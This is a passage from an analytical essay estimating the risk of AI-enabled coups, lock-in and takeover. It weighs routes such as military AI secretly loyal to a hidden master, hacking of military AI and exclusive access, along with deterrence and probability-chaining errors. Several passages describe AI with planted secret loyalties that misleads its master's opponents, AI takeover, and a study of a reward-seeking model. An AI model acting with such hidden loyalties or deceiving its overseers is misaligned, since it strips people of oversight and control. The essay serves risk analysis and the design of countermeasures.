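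Iran is Anastasopoulos and Lian's starkest case. The regime installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. They say the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. They take this as evidence of how little AI could do, but it is evidence about surveillance, which is only part of what a ruler needs. The regime survived because it had enough people willing to shoot. Obedient armed robots would take over that work, so if they existed, Iran would be an argument for the capability premise.

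The two authors also concede that AI works well when the state already knows whom it is looking for. On the first day of a coup, the plotters have a list of legislators, judges and generals to find. Picking out unknown opponents among millions matters more once the plotters are trying to stay in power, so these findings apply mainly to the lasting-harm premise.

Feldstein and Joshi (2026) find in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that digital tools have helped both sides. The average score for digital repression (surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation) rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, though that count is hard to interpret because the average also moved. Digital repression grew in China and Russia, but also in countries where it had historically been low, such as the United States and Italy. They consider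 AI a big factor because it lets security forces search huge amounts of data quickly and is getting cheaper for poorer states.

On the other side, they credit new channels of communication and the exposure of corruption with helping Hungarian voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media forced their leaders out. These cases support the view that a technology's effects depend on politics, because similar tools served rulers in some countries and their opponents in others. They provide less evidence about AI, because much of the effect came from smartphones and social media, and none of the defeated leaders had security forces that could function without people.

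AI-assisted force doesn't guarantee a political result either. Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with AI's help. However, bombing a foreign country is a poor model for a coup, because a plotter starts inside the capital and needs officials to keep obeying whoever is in charge there.

This version of the objection targets the control and success premises. Institutions help decide whom AI obeys and can resist someone who misuses it, although it is uncertain how resilient courts and legislatures would be in a crisis.

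### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AI make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to handle it, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and decisions made by a few people. O'Sullivan also argues that governments focus on hypothetical systems and neglect present harms, such as the algorithms that monitor warehouse workers.

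O'Sullivan describes how a forecast can be self-fulfilling. For decades people have predicted that human-level AI is about twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investing now and late enough to postpone accountability. Money and researchers then move towards that goal, leaving other kinds of AI research short of both. Once governments treat computing power as a strategic resource, whoever controls the data centres gains influence.

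This challenges the evidence for the capability premise in the argument about coups, because readers should discount predictions from people who profit when others believe them. Salvaggio (2026) gives a good example in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the evaluation organisation METR published a report that Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with development. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice. METR acknowledged substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence.

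Those are reasons to treat the estimate cautiously, but someone who gains from a claim may still be right. The evidence for AI's abilities also does not come only from companies, since a government body ran the December hacking tests. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than O'Sullivan and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. That may be a fair complaint about the term, but one can describe drones that obey one person, or software that breaks into networks, without using it.

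O'Sullivan's account also gives some support to the control premise. If belief in superintelligence persuades governments to give a few companies money, chips and secrecy, control will become more concentrated whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A leader who believes this has a reason to gather AI into few hands and to fear anyone else who has it, even if determinism is false as a theory of history. That makes the attempt premise more likely too.

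Critics of determinism can therefore share much of the worry about power grabs. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asked whether rivalry with China was bringing government and technology companies dangerously close together. Narayanan said this was "absolutely something to worry about" and called talk of a Manhattan Project for human-level AI deeply misguided.

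### The reply that choices make a coup likelier

Forethought argues only that an AI-enabled coup *could* happen. When it announced its report, it urged people in labs and governments to act and pointed them to 15 pages of countermeasures. It would have had no reason to do this if it thought the technology settled the outcome. The reply to the objection is that AI makes a coup possible with fewer people, but human choices still affect how likely one is.

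The reply works well against the claim that politics decides how people use technology, because Forethought accepts that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that people can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects. One of those points is an army's decision about whom its robots obey, and a president can intervene there just as a legislature can.

However, the mere possibility of an outcome doesn't make it likely. Anyone who puts the control premise at 50% has to believe that people will quite often choose badly despite the warnings. Forethought's reasons for expecting that, such as military competition and haste in a crisis, are claims about politics. Testing them means looking at what governments and companies do, so the Pentagon's contracts are better evidence than another benchmark score.

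The reply is weakest if adoption is slow. If armies took thirty years to automate, a coup would still be possible, but people would have decades to notice and change bad designs. To show that the danger is urgent, defenders need to argue that automation could happen quickly, for example because a company gains a sudden lead in AI or an army buys everything at once during a war. A president's coup depends on speed much less than a chief executive's does. An automated army could result from ten or twenty years of ordinary purchases, and slow adoption would help only if officials used the time to insist that the machines be designed to follow the law.

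## Whether the seizure would last, and how bad it would be

A successful coup in the country that leads in AI would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers came to control most of the world, their regime lasted, and most of the future's potential value was lost as a result. A dictatorship can be horrific without meeting these conditions. The worst regimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, but they fell or softened within decades, and much of the world stayed outside their control.

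### From one country to the world

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the military argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that a lead in superintelligence would leave other armies "hopelessly outclassed" within years. For example, robot factories could produce billions of drones.

A country might also come to dominate without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on making more workers, and bigger economies might then grow faster. Davidson models this as:

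Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. With k = 0.01, an economy that starts twice as big as another is 6 times as big after 40 years and 51 times as big after 49. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 50 years, so it can describe real growth only for a while.

Smaller economies could keep up by trading with one another, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same historical comparison and says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". Anyone who seized the US government would inherit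 that ambition.

The most serious obstacle is that followers can copy what the leader invents. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by directing foreign factories, which would then build the new robots abroad. An elected government would have to forbid its companies from doing this. Forethought thinks a group that had staged a coup would find this much easier, because it could run the economy with obedient AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adds that secrets would leak less once no human researcher knew them. But rivals could still buy a robot and take it apart.

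A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. If a country produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep them even after others caught up technologically. This argument is speculative, and Davidson is tentative about its conclusions.

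A chief executive who tried this without first taking over a state would find it harder. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. The company's capital would have to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Davidson would bet against such fast growth right after AI matched humans, but later came to think it more plausible once AI had greatly improved itself.

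### Nuclear weapons and rival states

Rival states with nuclear weapons could resist even a much stronger country. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, point out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the US can make Russia do, because Russia could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

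To remove this threat, an attacker would have to destroy all of Russia's weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the surviving missiles. Submarines are especially hard to find, and a single one may carry 200 warheads. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so a ruler would have to risk the country's destruction by trusting that an AI system had found every weapon.

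*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected more by the cost of countering them than by physical limits. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI did the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make it affordable to watch the oceans with satellites and underwater drones and to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which would reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to order one.

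The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect threatened states to respond with decoys, jamming and more warheads, but accept that dangerous gaps could open if AI advanced faster than those states could adapt. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a desperate state with weaker AI could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent.

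A coup could weaken some of the restraints on a nuclear first strike. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 and didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. A ruler with an automated army would care less about public opinion. But one who expected to rule for centuries would have more to lose if the strike missed even one submarine and it retaliated.

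Deterrence works better against invasion than against economic growth. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers don't credibly threaten nuclear war over conflicts that don't endanger their own survival, so the leader in AI could still win proxy wars. A state seems even less likely to start a nuclear war over a rival's solar panels in space, at least until it was clear what they would lead to.

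For now, nuclear states are strengthening their deterrents. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February, China is building up its arsenal, and France plans to enlarge its own. This makes war more dangerous but a quick conquest of the world less likely. But the US is building the Golden Dome missile defence system, a step towards what Pimpale describes.

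### How dictatorships end

Dictatorships have usually ended through death, succession, revolt or defeat. Francisco Franco died in 1975, and the king he had chosen to succeed him helped Spain hold free elections within two years. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising. Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979 and drove out Idi Amin.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-like general abilities could make a regime last far longer. They think it would be technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Writers on the subject call this lock-in.

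Human institutions drift because new people keep replacing the old ones, and no one can copy a founder's mind into a successor. But a computer can copy an AI system exactly and correct errors in the copies. If each stored digit has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, keeping three independent copies and using the majority value cuts the chance of an error to 0.03%, and five copies cut it to 0.001%. A regime could also keep the original AI and compare later versions with it, or ask it what an old instruction meant.

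A ruler's death would matter less if an AI went on pursuing the ruler's goals. The ruler wouldn't need to trust an heir to do this, as Franco did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that rapid research could greatly extend healthy lives, so the ruler might also die much later. Revolts would rarely succeed if the soldiers were machines that couldn't change sides.

Foreign defeat is the exception, because AI can't rule it out while strong rivals exist. A dictatorship confined to one country might control its own people for centuries and still lose a war, so a regime is much more likely to endure if it has already spread to the whole world.

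Lock-in being feasible doesn't make it likely. The ruler would have to want permanent goals, be able to state them, and have AI that really shared them. Error correction would preserve any mistake along with everything else, and AI that turned out to have other aims could bring about an AI takeover. The plotters could also fall out before the system was complete. Forethought expects that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies with AI, which gives those allies a reason to move against the ruler before that happens.

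Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own argument that AI could make this century uniquely important, and calls the blog's main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". The case that AI could remove particular causes of collapse is fairly strong, but the claim that lock-in could last millions of years is an extrapolation that can't be tested against any existing institution.

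### Why Carlsmith could be nearly certain

Carlsmith could put his final premise at 95% because it is conditional on nearly everyone having permanently lost power. The future could then still go well only if AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge happened to create something valuable.

Carlsmith is unconvinced by the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to share the same goals because those goals are right. An AI built to lose at chess, for example, won't start trying to win as it gets smarter. He leaves open that AI systems might be conscious and happy, or partly share human values. Even so, the 95% estimate may be too high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that several things people mean by "disempowerment" fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

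The matching premise about human power grabs is less settled because at least one person still has power, and that person might keep humane values, share power or allow reform. This possibility makes the definition of existential catastrophe harder to apply. Carlsmith notes that an excellent future remains "open" to a totalitarian regime in the sense that the regime could choose it, just as he could choose to jump out of a window. A dictator who could still reform hasn't caused an existential catastrophe if the definition requires destroying the best available future, but he may well have if it only requires making good futures much less likely.

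### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025), Davidson argued that a human ruler could be worse than an AI one. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers train AI to be helpful and honest, and can watch it far more closely than a society watches its members. Davidson also thought the AI models of the time were kinder and more patient than most people.

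But we should compare the humans and AI systems that would seize power, since typical ones wouldn't. Davidson points out that we know less about what future AI will value, so an AI that seizes power might be much worse than the average AI. As a toy example, suppose we score values so that higher is better, with humans averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, 16% of each group would do so. Among them, the humans average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.1, even though AI scores higher overall.

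Davidson doesn't think the cut-off works this way, because whether someone seizes power depends more on whether they respect laws and other people's control than on how good their ultimate goals are. An AI might reject human control and still have absorbed decent values. The people most willing to seize power, however, are likely to be unusually narcissistic, ruthless or manipulative. Humans can also be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with alien goals probably wouldn't be. Once secure, a ruler would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone, which counts in the human's favour. Davidson tentatively concludes that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

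Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that AI is much more likely to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas AI trained by trial and error often learns goals its trainers never intended. One commenter replied that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed other people's cooperation. Another answered that survivors could still hope for a better world later, which extinction would rule out.

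That answer is persuasive only if the regime isn't locked in. If it is, survival could mean endless misery, and even the commenter who defended survival made an exception for eternal torture. The case that AI would be kind has also weakened since January 2025. Davidson had warned that training on automated tasks might reward productivity more than decency, and the reward-seeking model that Qi, Wright and colleagues studied in 2026 is consistent with that concern. Human takeover looks less likely than AI takeover to end in extinction, but it still isn't safe, especially under a cruel ruler.

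### How many people would need to share power

Even a decent ruler could waste most of the future by never considering other uses for it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* therefore examines how many people with different values should hold power. In its main model, most powerholders want a pleasant life in our galaxy and don't care about the rest of the universe. A rare few, called bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Equally committed rivals want to use the same distant resources for something else. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

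If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the average result for N randomly chosen powerholders is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ).

| Powerholders | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

More powerholders also make it easier to fund things that everyone values a little. If each person values a shared good a thousandth as much as their own favourite project, a joint deal to fund it benefits everyone only if at least 1,000 people take part. Powerholders could also challenge one another's values, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that agree with him. But if one person could destroy everything, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to do it. Weighing these effects, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to a million, and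 suspects that considerations outside the models would raise it.

These figures depend on guesses about how common bodhisattvas are, ranging from one person in four to one in a million. The model also assumes value keeps growing in proportion to the resources spent well. On that assumption, a kind dictator who gave billions of people good lives but ignored distant galaxies would have achieved almost nothing. Someone who thinks good lives for everyone on Earth are most of what matters would judge the same regime far more favourably, and might not call it an existential catastrophe.

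The model more firmly supports a narrower conclusion about coups, that ten people who seize power together might bring little more moral diversity than one. In the model, powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a group that seizes power together would probably come from the same company or administration. Adding people from outside their circle would help more, but the group would have to agree to share power while it still had a reason to.

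## One chain of premises or many separate routes

The five-premise breakdown treats a human power grab as requiring every premise to hold, but the control premise can come true through open loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access, and a plotter may need only one of these. Probability estimates tend to be low when an argument has many necessary steps and high when it has many alternative routes. Two forecasters could get very different probabilities from the same evidence just by arranging it differently.

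### Steps that must all hold

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs every step to hold. For n steps, the product of conditional probabilities is:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Someone who gives each of five steps a probability of 80% gets 33% for the conclusion, and someone who gives each step 50% gets 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 on each step but by more than ten on the conclusion.

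Splitting a premise into more steps can also lower the total. The secret-loyalty version of the control premise has four steps, from planting the loyalty to getting the AI into an army. If a forecaster replaced the control premise with those four steps and gave each 50%, the chain would have eight steps and the total would fall from 3% to 0.4%, though nothing about the world had changed. The four steps would have to average about 84% to keep the control premise at 50%.

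### Routes that are each enough

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several routes would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model and the work of Nate Soares, who expects AI to end in disaster, as a disjunctive one.

The easiest way to calculate a disjunctive risk is to find the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1. For independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

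P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

We can write the right-hand side as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π means "multiply all of these together". If the routes aren't independent, the answer can be quite different. Every row below has four routes, each with a 5% chance of success.

| How the four routes are related | Calculation | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
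| They exclude one another | 4 × 0.05 | 20% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| All need a shared condition with a 25% chance, and each then has an independent 20% chance | 0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁴) | 14.8% |
| They all succeed or fail together | 0.05 | 5% |

With probabilities this small, adding them gives nearly the same answer as treating the routes as independent. If each of the four routes had a 30% probability, adding would give an impossible 120%, independence would give 76%, and complete overlap would give 30%.

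Whether routes exclude one another depends partly on what their probabilities measure. A forecaster who gives a route 5% may mean the chance that it is the route by which somebody first takes over a given state. Only one plot can be first, so the forecaster can add the routes' probabilities. If the 5% is instead the chance that the route would work for anyone who tried it, several routes could be open at once, and adding their probabilities would count some futures more than once.

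### Forethought's grid of routes

Forethought matches its three risk factors (singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access) to four ways of staging a coup with military AI and to the conventional kinds of coup and backsliding.

| Route | Risk factor behind it | Must the army already use autonomous AI? | A rule Forethought proposes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed command structure gives one person control of military AI | Singular loyalty | Yes | Divide control among several people |
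| Military AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | Secret loyalty | Yes | Build it with AI from several independent developers |
| Someone hacks military AI | Exclusive access | Yes | Use the best hacking AI to secure critical systems first |
| Someone quickly and secretly builds a new force | Exclusive access | No | Put weapons development under government oversight |
| A conventional coup or backsliding, with help from AI | Any of the three | No | Keep government AI from serving partisan interests |

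This argument is only partly disjunctive. Any row could end in a coup, but all the rows depend on AI far more capable than today's, and three of them also need an army that has already deployed autonomous AI widely.

A large lead in AI also links some of the rows, though less obviously. If one company's AI designed most military systems in a hurry, it might reuse the same software in many of them, and a few flaws could then expose most of the army to hacking. The lead would also make a secret loyalty harder for outsiders to detect, and would help the company design its own weapons. The first row and some versions of the last don't require such a lead, because a president could get loyal AI for the army or the civil service from any of several evenly matched suppliers.

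The structure is therefore mixed, with shared premises at the start and branches in the middle:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(at least one route succeeds | capability) × P(lasting harm | capability and success)

The middle factor replaces the control, attempt and success premises, because each route has its own version of all three. A president and a chief executive gain control in different ways, aren't equally likely to try, and face different obstacles. The route probably affects lasting harm too, so the last factor is an average over the routes that succeed.

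Forethought says its list of routes is not exhaustive. Its grid has no row for an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate of November 2026. This may be because the autocrat already rules a state and doesn't need a coup. Leaving out a route makes a forecaster's total too low.

### What shared conditions do to the total

An example with invented numbers shows how much the shared conditions matter. Suppose AI has become capable enough, and the army has a 40% chance of deploying autonomous AI widely. If the army does so, each of the three routes that depend on that deployment has a 10% chance of success. Whether or not it does, secretly building a new force has a 3% chance of success and a conventional coup has a 5% chance. The routes are otherwise independent.

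If the army deploys autonomous AI, the chance of a successful coup is 1 − 0.9³ × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 33%. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%. With a 40% chance of deployment, the overall chance of a successful coup is about 18%.

Making military AI impossible to hack would lower this total to about 15%, while keeping autonomous AI out of the army would lower it to about 8%. A measure that acts on a condition the routes share can therefore do as much as several measures that each block one route. Forethought says two of its proposed rules apply across the routes: AI should follow the law, and AI that is good at general strategy should be widely available.

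These figures assume that plotters don't change their plans. A president who couldn't get an obedient army might try to rig an election instead, which would raise the 5% for conventional routes. Blocking a route reduces the total by less if the same people can switch to another.

A measure against one danger can also make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between measures that tighten control over AI, such as limiting the best models to governments or trusted parties, and measures that spread it more widely. A government that merged all AI projects into one would take the best AI away from company executives and might keep it safer from foreign thieves. But Forethought points out that nobody outside the merged project would be able to check its AI for secret loyalties, and that the army would depend on a single supplier. A forecaster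 who lowered the probability of one route because of such a merger would have to raise the probability of several others.

### Whether interaction raises the risk

Forethought argues that its three risk factors reinforce one another, making the risk "even higher than if the risk factors were independent". A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to plant secret loyalties in later systems. A president with exclusive access to a powerful AI adviser could use it to get loyal AI into the army and to judge whether that AI would support a coup. A secretly loyal AI could create exclusive access by working properly only for its hidden master and giving the master's opponents bad advice.

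That depends on how many of the factors a coup needs. Suppose each of the three has a 30% chance of occurring.

| How the factors are related | Chance of all three | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 66% |
| Partly linked: two futures are equally likely, and each factor has a 50% chance in one and 10% in the other | 6.3% | 57% |
| They always occur together | 30% | 30% |

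If a coup required all three factors, perfect correlation among them would make it about eleven times as likely as if they were independent. If any one factor were enough, perfect correlation would cut the risk by more than half, because all three would be absent more often.

However, the table holds each factor's probability at 30%, while Forethought describes causes that could raise those probabilities. Suppose singular loyalty has a 30% chance, and secret loyalty has a 20% chance whether or not singular loyalty occurs. The chance of at least one is then 44%, and the chance of both is 6%. Now suppose obedient AI researchers make secret loyalties easier to plant, so singular loyalty raises the chance of secret loyalty from 20% to 50%. The chance of both rises to 15%, but the chance of at least one is still 44%, because the extra secret loyalties appear only in futures that already had singular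 loyalty.

On these numbers, the interaction raises the risk only if two factors together are more dangerous than one, which they probably are. In Forethought's story of the project director, obedient AI researchers don't give him an army themselves, but they let him plant the secret loyalties that do. So Forethought's claim is right if the comparison is with a world where the factors don't affect one another.

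But the interaction is a poor reason to raise an estimate that already includes it. In the example, the overall probability of secret loyalty is 29% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%), which already includes the help from obedient researchers. Treating the two factors as independent, with probabilities of 30% and 29%, would give a 50% chance of at least one and a 9% chance of both, when the correct figures are 44% and 15%. If the two factors are equally dangerous on their own, correcting this mistake raises the estimated risk of a coup only if having both is more than twice as dangerous as having one.

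### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people who work on AI risk distrust long chains of probabilities, partly because of a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

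The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and described three errors that usually produce it. The first is failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015 at every stage. But a candidate who had won the first four would have proved much stronger than Silver had thought. Even people who know to make this assumption find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a success they are only imagining.

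The second error is to overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage. The third comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities, so almost anything looks unlikely if the list of stages is long enough. The markets' 74% implied about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky remarks how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market behind them. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such multi-stage estimates may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

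The five premises about human power grabs are open to all three errors. For example, the success premise should be estimated on the assumption that someone already commands AI that can replace soldiers and has decided to use it. In most such futures, auditors have missed a secret loyalty, or a legislature has let a president take personal command of the robots. Institutions that have already failed are more likely to fail again, so an estimate of 10% based on today's courts, armies and auditors could be much too low.

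A forecaster can make the same mistake by splitting the capability premise into separate skills. *the bullseye framework my case against ai doom* argues that advanced AI will be flawed, especially at things it wasn't meant to do, such as conquering the planet. A reply points out that developers may well train AI in many of the necessary skills, such as strategic planning and controlling physical systems. If the same training improves several skills, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent gives too low an estimate.

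### Critics of the fallacy

Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that every probability in it was already conditional on the earlier steps, and that one path to success was far more likely than the others. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) treats Yudkowsky's argument as a description of one way to get a prediction wrong, which is a more modest claim than that the method itself is a fallacy.

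Other readers were divided. One defended the point about conditioning. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a patient would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody had developed a way to revive people. Going back through some 30 probabilities to allow for this would be daunting.

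Another reader complained that the name makes it too easy to dismiss any staged estimate without finding an error in it. A third reported that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time and predicted well. This is only one person's recollection, but it is a good reason not to reject staged estimates outright. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) maintains that such estimates are systematically too low.

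The same dispute returned when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The review split the case for extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and answered that the probability for each stage assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people can also err by not multiplying enough.

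Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the numbers conditional doesn't make them so. He especially objected to falling back on general uncertainty at every stage. Someone who thinks 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving AI in any given year, and multiplies it over a century, will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. Splitting the estimate into years makes disaster look likely in this example because survival requires every year to go well.

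Harms also noted that the chain leaves out people who misuse AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated this risk at 8%, about three times the figure for the whole chain, so even a careful estimate for the chain can be a poor estimate of the total risk.

### When safety is the long chain

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) lists things that must go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. For example, at least one leading developer must have enough time to make its AI safe, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Missing any of several such requirements could be fatal, so Soares describes the risk as disjunctive and puts it above 90%. Soares's earlier *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* had called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low.

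If survival requires five things that each have an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving and a 67% chance of disaster. If disaster is what requires five 80% steps, the same calculation gives it only a 33% chance. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist asks whether a long list of problems that people must solve resembles the fallacy that the pessimist has mocked elsewhere.

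Soares anticipated this objection and accepted part of it. The requirements are correlated, since a society competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances. But Soares doubts that society is that competent, citing the US government's ban on private testing early in the Covid pandemic. A commenter called titotal pointed out that the model also relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would be bound to defeat humanity.

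Soares leaves human misuse out of the model, but the same argument can be made about it. A democracy must block every route to a coup, while a plotter needs only one. However, each route is a chain of steps that the plotter must complete, and the democracy can block it at any of them. It can stop the president's route by refusing to buy the robots, by dividing command over them, or by building them to refuse unlawful orders. Calling the whole risk disjunctive is therefore as misleading as calling it conjunctive.

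### Adding too many routes

Splitting an outcome into many routes can inflate its estimated probability as easily as splitting it into many steps can shrink it. In *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that slightly overestimating each of many mutually exclusive routes and adding them up makes the total far too high. Suppose ten such routes each have a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster gives each of them 3% because 1% feels too dismissive. The total comes to 30% when it should be 10%.

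TFD observes that people rarely do this sum explicitly. They more often say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Forethought gives no probabilities for its rows, so it hasn't made an arithmetic error, but a reader who finds five scenarios fairly plausible could easily overestimate the overall probability.

Overlap between routes inflates the total even if the estimate for each route is right. If officers hack the army's AI adviser to help a conventional coup, a forecaster could count this under hacking, under conventional coups or, by mistake, under both. Sorting futures by who ends up in power would avoid some of this double counting, because each successful coup would be counted once, whatever methods the plotters combined.

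Adding the risk of human power grabs to the risk of AI takeover also double-counts futures in which both humans and AI systems seek power. If each risk is 10% and half of each comes from these shared futures, the combined risk is 15%, not 20%.

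## Published probabilities and the premises that carry the weight

Published probabilities for AI-enabled power grabs are scarce, and they differ in outcome, period and assumptions. The most detailed estimate appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, under the pen name nonplus. It is a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves the alignment problem, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

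Routes that involve a head of government account for most of that 23%. The largest two are a dictatorship that pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, that figure is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the danger and step in. An alliance with the head of government removes much of that obstacle, which may be why that route ranks so high.

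The ranges around these figures are wide. nonplus got them by mixing gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were finer-grained gut estimates. Such a model can help someone find inconsistencies in their beliefs, but it isn't evidence of how often presidents would try to seize power.

The outcome also isn't quite the same as a power grab, since a tiny group could come to control the future without staging a coup. A ruling group of several hundred people wouldn't count, though some people who study power concentration worry about groups of that size.

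### Davidson's 10%

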